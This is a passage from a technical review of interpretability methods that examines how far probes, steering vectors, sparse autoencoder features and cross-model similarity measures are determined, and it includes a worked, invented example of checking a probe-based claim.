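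McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy's activations and applied it to the other copies, before and after a Procrustes rotation fitted to one batch of activations. The table gives the ranges across layers of Pythia-70m.

| | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance the autoencoder explains | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation between a feature's activity in two copies | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

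A negative share means the reconstruction was worse than always predicting the mean. One rotation for each pair of models and layer was enough to correct this. The rotations' distance from the identity matrix averaged 31.99, compared with √(2 × 512) = 32.00 for a random rotation, and their eigenvalues were distributed like those of random rotations.

Most of the recovery of explained variance could come from lining up the high-variance directions. In the small transformer, Gaussian noise with matching mean and covariance scored 0.94 to 0.98, while rotated activations scored about 0.98 to 0.99. The correlations, which are better evidence about individual features, are modest. McCann also doesn't describe testing the rotations on a separate batch.

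McCann tested steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's output. Without a rotation, three vectors from one copy disturbed the other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they disturbed the original's. McCann recommends rotating the vectors first and states in the abstract that the rotation transfers them, but gives no results for rotated vectors.

McCann criticizes a common test for shared features, which matches the output directions of two sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity. In the middle layers of Pythia-70m, at least 99% of features had a match above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93, yet the autoencoders did not work on each other's models. McCann concludes that the output directions align while the autoencoder's input side reads from a rotated space.

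A random rotation should also turn the output directions, since they lie in the same residual stream, so that explanation does not fit. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match for a given direction has a cosine of about 0.16, so chance does not explain a value above 0.9 either. The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights, with training barely moving many of their directions. Training them from different random weights would test this. The failed transfer still shows that a high cosine does not establish that features carry over.

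Most coordinates do not correspond between copies, even though Adam singles out particular coordinates. McCann compared the rotation with the nearest reordering of the coordinates and found a distance of 29.6, about what a random rotation would give. If the copies had the same coordinates in a different order, this distance would be close to 0, and random sign flips would raise it only to about 22.6. The distance of 32.00 cannot distinguish a random rotation from a reordering, because reordering all 512 coordinates so that none stays in place gives exactly the same distance.

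A few outlier coordinates could still correspond, since three perfectly matched coordinates would lower the distance only from 29.6 to about 29.5. McCann also subtracts the mean activation before fitting, which removes most of the effect of outliers that are nearly constant across tokens. The two findings are compatible if Adam singles out a few coordinates and leaves the rest of the stream almost free to rotate.

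The representations of two models may differ by more than a rotation, since a general linear map aligned two copies of Pythia-160M somewhat better than a rigid map did.

### Whether models converge on a shared representation

Huh and colleagues make the much broader claim that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. They reason that each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer are possible for a model that can do many tasks.

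Huh and colleagues mainly measure similarity by finding an input's k nearest neighbours in each representation and computing the share of neighbours the two sets have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another. Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, and found that better language models had representations more similar to those of the vision models.

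Part of this trend depends on the measure. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models and calibrated the scores. After calibration, the correlation with language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour agreement. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry.

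*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) argues that the real contrast is between relations and distances. For each model, the paper connects all inputs into the network with the smallest total link length, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that two models share. This global measure also rose with capability, and its correlation with neighbour agreement was 0.968. Some of that correlation is automatic, because a minimum spanning tree links every input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree.

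You and colleagues then reduced the weight of a shared link when its length differed between the two models. At a setting where a 10% difference cuts the weight to 0.39, the local and global scores fell to 39% and 35% of their original values. Any such penalty lowers the scores, but stricter penalties also made the scores rise less with model capability. A researcher could therefore expect another capable model to group inputs similarly, but not to place them at the same distances.

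Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 inputs, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and they may be only loosely related to the input. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million image–text pairs, agreement between a vision and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A larger collection makes the test stricter, but agreement between models of the same kind stayed stable. Agreement also persisted when the neighbourhood always covered 1% of the collection. Both models might separate cars from boats but organise the cars differently, with the vision model retrieving cars in the same pose and the language model retrieving captions about the same make of car.

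These measurements compare models with each other, not with the world. Convergence is evidence that models learn consistent representations, which is statistical identifiability at most. The claim about reality requires structural identifiability, meaning that the representations match the world's underlying structure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, a 2026 paper, accepts that embeddings share semantic structure but rejects the inference that this structure reflects an underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML*, also from 2026, objects that some of the agreement between models may come from spurious correlations.

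Agreement between two models would be better evidence that they are correct if their errors were independent. But large models often learn from overlapping web data, and people choose what to photograph and how to describe it, so the models' errors may be related. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that different senses record different information. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour. If neither the pictures nor the captions record a factor, two models can agree perfectly while both leave it out.

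## How far directions from probes, steering and sparse autoencoders are determined

Similarity scores describe a whole layer, but researchers often want to pick out one direction in it and give it a meaning, such as "truth" or "formality". The three main ways to do this are to train a probe on labelled examples, to add a vector to the activations and watch how the output changes (steering), and to train a sparse autoencoder, which learns thousands of directions without labels. With each method, a direction can work well even when many others would work equally well.

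### Two ways for a direction to transform

A linear probe computes w·h + b from a representation h and predicts a label from the sign of the result. If an allowed transformation multiplies every representation by an invertible matrix A, a probe with weights A⁻ᵀw and the same b makes the same predictions, because (A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) = w·h. Every probe on one network therefore has an equivalent probe on the other, so the best achievable accuracy is the same for both.

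The angle between two probes is not determined by their predictions or the network's outputs. Suppose a probe for tense has the weights (1, 0) and a probe for sentiment has (1, 1), which gives a cosine of 0.71. If we stretch the second axis tenfold, the weights become (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and the cosine rises to 0.995. The probes now point in almost the same direction, although their predictions and the network's outputs are unchanged.

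Another common way to find a direction is to subtract one class's average representation from the other's. This difference of means, v, becomes Av because it is a difference between representations. Under the same stretch, the vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 10) if it is a difference of means and (1, 0.1) if it is a probe's weight vector.

The best probe's weights and the difference between the class averages can point in different directions even before any stretch. Let the first coordinate be y + n, where y is the label (1 or −1) and n is unrelated noise, and let the second be n. The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference is (2, 0). The best probe has the weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate removes the noise. The second coordinate gets as much weight as the first even though its average is the same in both classes, so a large weight on a coordinate doesn't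 show that the network stores the label there.

The same two rules cover all three tools.

| Vector or number | After h becomes Ah |
|---|---|
| Probe weights w | A⁻ᵀw |
| Encoder weights of one sparse-autoencoder feature | Multiplied by A⁻ᵀ |
| Difference of class means | Multiplied by A |
| Steering vector v | Av |
| Output direction of one sparse-autoencoder feature | Multiplied by A |
| Effect of v on the probe's score, w·v | Unchanged |

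### How a penalty changes the probe

Most researchers train probes with a penalty on the squared length of w, and this breaks the correspondence between twin networks. Suppose both coordinates equal the label y in all the training data. A regression probe with penalty strength 1 minimises

(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² + w₂²,

and the solution is (0.33, 0.33). If we stretch the second coordinate tenfold, the solution becomes (0.01, 0.10), which has the same effect as the weights (0.01, 0.98) on the original coordinates. Large coordinates need only small weights, so the penalty favours them.

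Both probes classify all the training data correctly. On a new input where the original coordinates have opposite signs, such as (1, −1), the first probe gives 0 and the second gives −0.97. A stretch that has no effect on the network's outputs can therefore change how a penalised probe behaves on unusual inputs.

Penalising the variance of the probe's output, wᵀΣw, avoids this, because the variance stays the same under any invertible linear map. (Σ is again the covariance matrix of the representations.) Whitening the representations before applying the ordinary penalty has the same effect. In the example, neither remedy would determine how to divide the weight between the coordinates, since the training data contain no information about it.

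Dropping the penalty doesn't always help. When a layer has thousands of coordinates and the researcher has a few hundred examples, a flat boundary can usually separate the classes perfectly. The logistic loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, and gradient descent turns the probe towards the boundary with the widest margin. The margin is a distance, so it also depends on the stretch.

A probe's high accuracy on held-out text is evidence that a linear readout can recover the property from the probed layer on similar text. It doesn't show that the network uses the property, or that the probe's weight vector is the direction along which the network represents it.

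### Searching for truth without labels

Using labels to find out what a model knows is a problem because people can only label statements according to their own beliefs. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

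CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It normalises the activations of the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe then assigns a probability p⁺ to the first text and p⁻ to the second, and training minimises the sum over all pairs of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

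The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term prevents the probe from giving 0.5 every time. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for one that gives 0.5 and 0.5. Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a language model are likely to be consistent in this way.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the objective does not distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. The proof substitutes such a property into the objective. For example, let h(q) be 1 if the question q has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and set p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q). The first term is then [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0, and the second is 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The probe therefore reaches the lowest possible loss by reporting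 whether each question has an even number of letters.

A second theorem shows that for any trained probe, there is another with the same loss that gives whatever answers we choose. To construct it, we replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the original probe's answer differs from the one we want. The consistency term doesn't change, because p⁺ + p⁻ − 1 only switches sign. The confidence term doesn't change either once it treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, a correction that Farquhar and colleagues make to the original loss.

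Farquhar and colleagues caution that the theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them. Linearity is a weak restriction when the layer is wide and there are few questions, because a linear probe can then reproduce almost any labelling. It matters more with many questions, and what CCS finds then depends on which features the layer represents linearly and which of those training favours.

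Their experiments show that the favoured feature need not be truth. In one, they asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. Many of the 50 training runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting weights, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

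A more realistic version inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. In a third experiment, the prompt described only Alice's general views, and almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the topic where it differed from the correct answer. With a model tuned to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

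Two much simpler methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and clustering, also detected the planted words. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA made similar predictions in general, although PCA doesn't use negation and only finds the direction of greatest variance. They conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent. Stretching a representation changes its variances, so it can also change which feature is most prominent.

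Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same trouble, especially in separating what a model knows from what a character it simulates would say. The tests they propose would be useful for any such method. These involve planting a distracting feature, changing unimportant details of the prompt, and comparing the method with PCA. A direction that passes may still not represent truth, since some other consistent feature may match truth on all the test questions.

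### Steering vectors with the same effect

Steering with a vector v at strength α changes an activation h to h + αv. Getting the intended change in output doesn't show that v is the model's direction for the concept, because other vectors can have the same effect. Suppose h has two coordinates and the output of the later layers depends only on their sum. Adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) to (3, 4) gives coordinates that sum to 8. The two vectors are perpendicular, but they steer the network identically at every strength and for every input. More generally, adding any multiple of their difference, (1, −1), to a steering vector doesn't change its effect.

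We could try to pick out one vector by choosing the shortest with the desired effect, which is (0.5, 0.5) in this example. If we stretch the second axis tenfold, the shortest vector in the new network is (0.99, 0.10), or (0.99, 0.01) in the original coordinates. Each network therefore has a unique shortest vector, but the two vectors point in different directions.

The length of a steering vector is still informative within one network. If later layers respond to only one direction, k mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length can each match the effect of a vector of length 1 along that direction only if they are at least √k long, so a hundred of them would have to be at least ten times as long. Finding many perpendicular steering vectors is therefore less surprising if they are also much longer than the first one.

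Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend the argument to language models. Steering with a vector v at a small strength α changes the logits by about αJv, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the layer's activations. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order. The argument is sound wherever such a v₀ exists, but J differs from prompt to prompt, and v₀ has to be in the null space for all of them. A vocabulary also has many more tokens than the layer has coordinates, so J can in principle have full column rank, in which case no such v₀ exists.

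Whether real models have a large shared null space is therefore an empirical question. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they averaged the difference in activations across 50 pairs of contrasting prompts to get a steering vector. They then added random perpendicular vectors and scored the generated text with ready-made classifiers.

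Venkatesh and Kurapath measured the change with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and counted values below 0.2 as negligible. The mean over ten random vectors per trait was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. A larger test with 50 random vectors gave values between 0.08 and 0.29, with three of the ten combinations of model and trait above 0.2. On some sets of prompts, the value for truthfulness and agreeableness was about 0.7, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

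The perturbed vector still contains all of v, so these results mainly show that adding random directions has little effect on the classifier scores, not that v itself can be replaced.

The logits also changed a great deal, whereas a vector in the null space would not change them. When the added vector was as long as v, it moved Qwen's logits 85% to 105% as far as v had, and Llama's 54% to 84% as far. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing v with a random vector of the same length changed the logits more than adding one did. This is expected, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart. If all directions mattered equally, adding the vector would change the logits about 0.71 times as much as replacing v, and for Qwen the ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73.

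Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the null space by counting the directions in which the activations for 200 prompts vary. Those activations can vary in at most 199 directions, so the estimate does not measure which directions have no effect on the later layers' output. The two acknowledge that they did not verify that the estimated space matches the null space of J.

Their comparison of two extraction methods bears more directly on uniqueness. For each trait, they computed one vector as the difference of means and another as the first principal component of the activations. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but Cohen's d between the resulting texts never exceeded 0.27. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in broadly opposite directions yet produced similar scores. Non-uniqueness would explain this, but so would both vectors having little effect. Comparing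 each with the unsteered model would distinguish the two explanations.

Other behaviours may have no single direction. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that several distinct directions gave similar control over one form of refusal, and that even five dimensions did not fully capture another.

A direction can be stable without being unique. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares steering vectors computed from small samples with a reference vector computed from 500 pairs of activations. For most of its 36 data sets, 100 pairs were enough to reach a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the reference. Some of this agreement is automatic if the small samples come from the same 500 pairs. The result shows that one method gives a repeatable direction, which is useful in practice,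 but another method might just as repeatably give a different one.

Researchers sometimes use a probe's weights as a steering vector. This adds a further ambiguity, because the weights don't transform in the same way as the representation. Suppose later layers compute a score with the weights (1, 1), and a probe has learned the same weights. Steering with (1, 1) raises the score by 2. If the second axis is stretched tenfold and the later layers are adjusted to compensate, both sets of weights become (1, 0.1), and steering with the probe's weights raises the score by only 1.01. The two networks have the same outputs and equally accurate probes, but steering with the probe's weights has about half the effect in the second network. A difference of means avoids this problem because it transforms with the representation.

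A successful steering experiment supports the claim that adding a particular vector to one network, at a particular layer and strength, causes a particular change in its output. To claim that the direction represents the concept, a researcher would also have to rule out other directions with the same effect.

### What sparsity adds

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to approximate each representation h as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. Its encoder computes a vector z of feature activations from h, most of them zero, and its decoder approximates h as Dz plus a constant. Each column of D is the output direction of one feature. Training penalises the reconstruction error and keeps z sparse, either by penalising the size of its entries or by retaining only the k largest (the TopK variant).

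Reconstruction alone doesn't determine a sparse autoencoder's directions D, because Dz = (DM⁻¹)(Mz) for any coefficients z and any invertible matrix M. Sparsity removes most of this freedom. Suppose the activations are (2, 0) and (0, 3). If the directions lie along the axes, each activation needs one nonzero coefficient. If we rotate the directions by 45 degrees, each needs two. For (2, 0), these are 1.41 and −1.41, so the sum of the absolute values rises from 2 to 2.83. ICA similarly narrows down the directions, but it relies on non-Gaussian factors instead of sparsity.

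Suppose every representation is exactly Dz, where z has at most k nonzero entries. The coefficients z are unique if any 2k columns of D are linearly independent. If two such lists z and z′ gave the same representation, D would send z − z′ to zero. This difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, so linear independence implies that z and z′ are equal. Classical results on dictionary learning show that D itself is unique, up to the order and scale of its columns, if the data also contain enough examples of enough different combinations of features.

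Several of these assumptions are doubtful for language models. Nobody knows whether activations are exactly sparse sums, and SAEs always leave some reconstruction error. Training may not reach the best solution. Some features may also occur only together, in varying amounts. The sums of two such features fill part of a plane, and many other pairs of directions in that plane describe the data equally well with two coefficients.

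Reconstruction error also makes an SAE's directions depend on the choice of coordinates. If the reconstruction is exact, the same sparse coefficients fit the stretched network, with directions AD in place of D. If it isn't, errors along the stretched axes add more to the loss, so training tends to favor features along those axes.

### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

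Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features. Two with about 32,000 features each, trained on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Chance can't explain these matches, because the closest of 32,000 random directions in 768 dimensions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with any given direction. The mismatches can't be due to arbitrary coordinates, because both SAEs in each pair take the same activations as input.

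Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a given one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in another SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A plausible explanation of a feature is therefore not evidence that the feature would reappear in another SAE.

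The share also depends on how researchers build and train the SAE. Larger dictionaries and more active features lowered it, and longer training raised it. SAEs with a penalty on coefficient size were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose report that earlier work using this penalty and smaller dictionaries found more than 90% of features shared on GPT-2. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

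They also note that the developers of Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs, initialized all of them with the same random seed. Two of these SAEs may therefore have similar features partly because of the shared seed.

### Stable subspaces and stability methods

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues studied the features that fail to reappear in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. For each feature, they recorded the share of other SAEs that had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own.

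On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The contrast with 30% and 42% is smaller than it looks because this SAE is smaller than the other two, it was trained on a different model's activations, and its features had to match only in the decoder.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off stable features harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. They used the larger number to make up for unstable features being active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11% for stable features.

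The unstable features still had structure. Together they lay mostly in a subspace with an effective dimension of about 60% of the full width, and the subspace they spanned in one run closely approximated the subspace in the others. In artificial data with known features confined to a small subspace, SAEs also recovered the subspace but not the individual features. This fits the example of two features in a plane, where the data determine the plane but not the axes within it.

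Even two unrelated 460-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional layer would overlap substantially, because each contains about 60% of the squared length of a random vector. Only overlap beyond that level is evidence that the runs found the same subspace.

If a feature recurs in nearly every run, a researcher can claim that the data and the training method favour that direction, but for an unstable feature they can defend only a claim about the subspace it shares with its neighbours. Both claims concern a fixed model. If the model is retrained too, the features may not transfer until a fitted rotation is applied to its activations, as McCann found.

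Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable SAE. They pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features that reappeared most often and trained briefly starting from those. The resulting SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. During the brief training, some features drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction.

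Some groups impose stability while training sparse autoencoders (SAEs). One anchors the directions to typical examples in the data, another ranks the features and requires the first few to reconstruct the activations alone, and a third trains on text that the model generated. Such constraints can make features easier to compare across studies, but they can't show that the model uses those features, because a constraint can produce agreement regardless of the data. For example, SAEs trained from the same seed on the same data in the same order would all be identical.

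### Does the architecture fix the directions?

In contrast, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that probes and SAEs succeed because a transformer has to pass information through linear steps, such as the unembedding matrix and the part of an attention head that moves information between tokens. Each step applies the same weights to the residual stream in every context. If a step reads out a feature, the part of the feature's representation that those weights read must therefore be the same whether the text says "France" or "the country of the Eiffel Tower".

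Their theorem assumes that some combination φ of the logits gives a feature's value in every context. If W is the unembedding matrix and h is the context's representation, that value is φᵀWh = w·h, with w = Wᵀφ. The representations of two contexts with the same value can therefore differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Saurez and colleagues conclude that the information about the feature lies in a subspace that doesn't depend on the context.

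The first part correctly explains that one probe can work across many contexts because the network uses one set of readout weights for all of them. Its main condition is that the feature is linearly readable, so it can't explain why a given feature would be.

Inferring a feature's location in the layer from its readout weights is less secure. Suppose w is (1, 1) and h is (3, 4), so the value is 7. The part of h along w, which we might call the feature's component, is (3.5, 3.5). If we stretch the second axis tenfold, w becomes (1, 0.1), h becomes (3, 40) and the value is still 7. But the part of h along w is now (6.93, 0.69), or (6.93, 0.07) in the original coordinates. The component has moved from the diagonal almost onto the first axis, although the network's outputs haven't changed. The architecture fixes the direction only relative to a given set of weights, and equivalent networks have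 different weights.

Saurez and colleagues also claim that a token's own representation points in the direction of its feature, so the vector for "France" can be used to detect France. This equates a representation, which transforms by A, with readout weights, which transform by A⁻ᵀ. If both are (1, 1) in one network, the representation becomes (1, 10) and the weights become (1, 0.1) in the stretched one, and their cosine falls from 1 to 0.20. The claim can hold in a particular trained model, but the linear readout doesn't guarantee it.

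It has some support as an empirical regularity. In LLaMA3-8B, Saurez and colleagues compared the vector for a class name with the average vector for sentences that describe the class without naming it. The class name was closer to its own sentences than to those of other classes in 86% to 98% of attention heads, depending on the data set. Using the class-name vectors as an untrained classifier gave 83% accuracy for five countries and 52% for six emotions. These accuracies are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of about a thousand heads for each task.

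In the experiment closest to the theorem, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the linear unembedding matrix. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same representation reached only about 20%. With some random seeds, the model still arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the probe succeeded. A nonlinear output layer therefore permits representations that a linear probe can't decode. This supports the claim that a linear output layer constrains the form of the last layer's representation, in line with the linear properties shared by all models that make the same predictions.

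The constraint requires only that a linear readout exist, and every equivalent network satisfies it with different weights. It also applies only to what the linear steps read. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features acting through nonlinear steps, such as the choice of which tokens to attend to, may not follow the same pattern. To determine the direction itself, a researcher needs a further constraint from training, such as a penalty that rules out stretches, or must state the direction together with the weights that read it.

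## How to check a claim from start to finish

The claim to check in this section is invented, as are its numbers. A researcher trains two linear probes on a language model's representations. One detects false statements, and the other detects prompts that come from a test of the model rather than ordinary use. The researcher reports, "The probe for 'this statement is false' and the probe for 'this is a test' have cosine 0.05, so the model keeps the two apart."

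The representation has only two coordinates, which keeps the arithmetic short. They are uncorrelated across the researcher's prompts and have standard deviations 1 and 10. The falsehood probe has weights (1, 0.05) and the test probe has weights (0, 1), so their cosine matches the reported one.

### Scope, layer and transformations

"The model keeps the two apart" could be a claim about one layer of this network, about every network trained in the same way, or about what later layers do with the information. The researcher can check the claim about one layer without retraining the network or intervening on it. A testable version of that claim is "In the last layer of this network, the falsehood score does not depend on whether the prompt is a test."

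Both probes read the last layer after the final normalisation step and its learned gains. If we multiply a coordinate's gain by 10 and divide that coordinate of every unembedding by 10, every logit stays the same. The predictions therefore don't rule out rescaling each coordinate or applying any other invertible linear map to the representation. If the final layer has biases, the predictions don't rule out shifts either, as Lee and Kondor show in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026).

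The cosine would pass the invariance test in the middle of the residual stream, because normalisation there fixes the representation up to rotation, and rotations don't change the cosine. Passing the test would not be enough to make it a good measure of separation.

### The random-transformation control

Standardising the data, a routine step before training a probe, divides the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 10. The probe weights are multiplied by the same numbers, so they become (1, 0.5) and (0, 10). The cosine between them is now 5 / (1.118 × 10) = 0.45. Every score is unchanged, so each probe's accuracy is too.

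A numerical control can reveal this problem even if nobody has worked out the algebra:

1. Draw a random factor for each coordinate, for example between 0.1 and 10.
2. Multiply the gains by these factors and divide the unembeddings by them.
3. Run the same prompts through both versions and confirm that all logits agree.
4. Recompute the measurement with the original probes rewritten for the new coordinates, then again with newly trained probes.

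The rewritten probes test only the measurement, while the new probes also test the training procedure. The table shows the rewritten probes for the original network and three draws.

| Factors | Falsehood weights | Test weights | Cosine | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (1, 0.05) | (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 and 3 | (2.5, 0.017) | (0, 0.33) | 0.007 | 0.45 |
| 2 and 0.5 | (0.5, 0.1) | (0, 2) | 0.20 | 0.45 |
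| 5 and 0.2 | (0.2, 0.25) | (0, 5) | 0.78 | 0.45 |

Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, ran a control of this kind on the language model Qwen3.5-9B by doubling the residual stream from layer 20 onwards. In 32-bit arithmetic, no logit changed by more than 0.000014. But the average diagonal entry of the matrix relating layer 19 to the final layer doubled, so Mazaheri excluded measurements based on the size of such matrices.

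In that experiment, rounding alone caused a drift of about 3% in a 16-bit format, too much to confirm that the outputs were equal. Doubling every layer would have left the matrix unchanged, so a stable value is informative only if the transformation could have changed it. An ordinary transformer has no parameter that doubles the stream partway through, so Mazaheri's second network has a slightly different architecture. Our example avoids this problem because its gains are already part of the model.

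### Replacing the measurement

The last column of the table suggests a replacement. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations, the correlation between the two probes' scores is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂) = 5 / √(1.25 × 100) = 0.45.

This number depends only on the scores, so rewriting the coordinates can't change it. Here it equals the cosine after standardising because the coordinates are uncorrelated. If they were correlated, we would have to whiten the data to get the same number from a cosine.

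Four equally common kinds of prompt are enough to produce these figures.

| Prompt | Representation | Falsehood score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statement, ordinary use | (−1, −10) | −1.5 | −10 |
| True statement, test | (−1, 10) | −0.5 | 10 |
| False statement, ordinary use | (1, −10) | 0.5 | −10 |
| False statement, test | (1, 10) | 1.5 | 10 |

Both probes classify every prompt correctly by the sign of the score. But the researcher's claim fails in its testable form, because moving a statement from ordinary use into a test raises its falsehood score by 1, half as much as making the statement false does. The weight is only 0.05, but it multiplies a coordinate with a large range.

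The first coordinate alone separates true from false statements and does not vary with the test property, so a probe with weights (1, 0) would work just as well. The correlation of 0.45 therefore does not show that the model mixes the two properties. It describes these two probes on these prompts, and it depends on the data in two ways.

The first is the sample we use to compare the scores. The next table changes only how often statements are false. The probes, the standard deviations and the equal numbers of tests and ordinary prompts stay the same.

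| False statements among tests | False statements in ordinary use | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.45 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.70 |

A balanced sample is the natural choice because the labels themselves are then uncorrelated.

The second is the sample the researcher trained the probes on. Suppose it had the mixture in the last row. A regression probe for falsehood with a penalty of strength 1 on its squared weights would then have the weights (0.46, 0.02), almost the same direction as (1, 0.05). Without the penalty, it would have (1, 0). The suspicious weight could therefore come entirely from the penalty and an unbalanced training set. If the researcher retrains both probes on balanced prompts without the penalty, the correlation falls to 0. That supports the narrower claim that a linear probe can read each property from this layer without picking up the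 other.

Any correlation also needs a chance baseline, which depends on the number of whitened coordinates. With two coordinates, about 70% of random pairs of directions in the whitened space have score correlations beyond ±0.45, but a correlation that large would be far outside the range of chance with thousands of coordinates.

An invariant measurement can still be bad. Mazaheri replaced the matrix entries with a concept's percentile rank among all tokens in the vocabulary, which the rescaling does not change. But with 248,320 tokens, the percentile ranks of the 1st and 25th tokens differ by only 0.0001. Percentile rank put the peak of an effect at layer 26, whereas the logarithm of the rank put it at layer 41.

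### Repeating the measurement on other seeds

If the claim is meant to hold for any retrained version of the model, the researcher retrains both probes on networks trained from other random seeds and computes the correlation between the two probes' scores in each network. The networks' coordinates do not need to match, because each correlation compares two scores from the same network.

Several groups have released models for this purpose. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with about 7,000 checkpoints in total. The original Pythia models bring the number of runs to ten per size. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) offers retrained copies of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. The Mistral suite, a 2021 academic project, is another set of models that predict the next token. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) applied the control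 on a small scale, repeating an analysis of attention heads on nine seeds of Pythia-14M at all 154 checkpoints.

Some training runs fail, and researchers should decide which to exclude before they see the result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight runs of one model, of which five converged. It separates the runs by quality before computing any measure of interpretability, because broken models can look easy to interpret. *PolyPythias* also identifies outlier runs.

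Seeds and prompts are separate sources of uncertainty. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), enlarging the training set seemed to improve a model fine-tuned with one seed. The 95% interval excluded zero, but it covered only the choice of test items. With three new seeds at each size, the averages differed by only one test item. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), intervals from resampling whole models were two to three times as wide as those from resampling pairs of models as if the pairs were independent. The Multi-Bootstrap, a method in *The MultiBERTs*, combines the uncertainty from training seeds and test data.

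The interval also has to match the claim. If ten seeds gave an average correlation of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% interval would be about 0.38 to 0.52 for the average and about 0.21 to 0.69 for the next single run. A claim about "any retrained version" needs the second interval.

### When only one model exists

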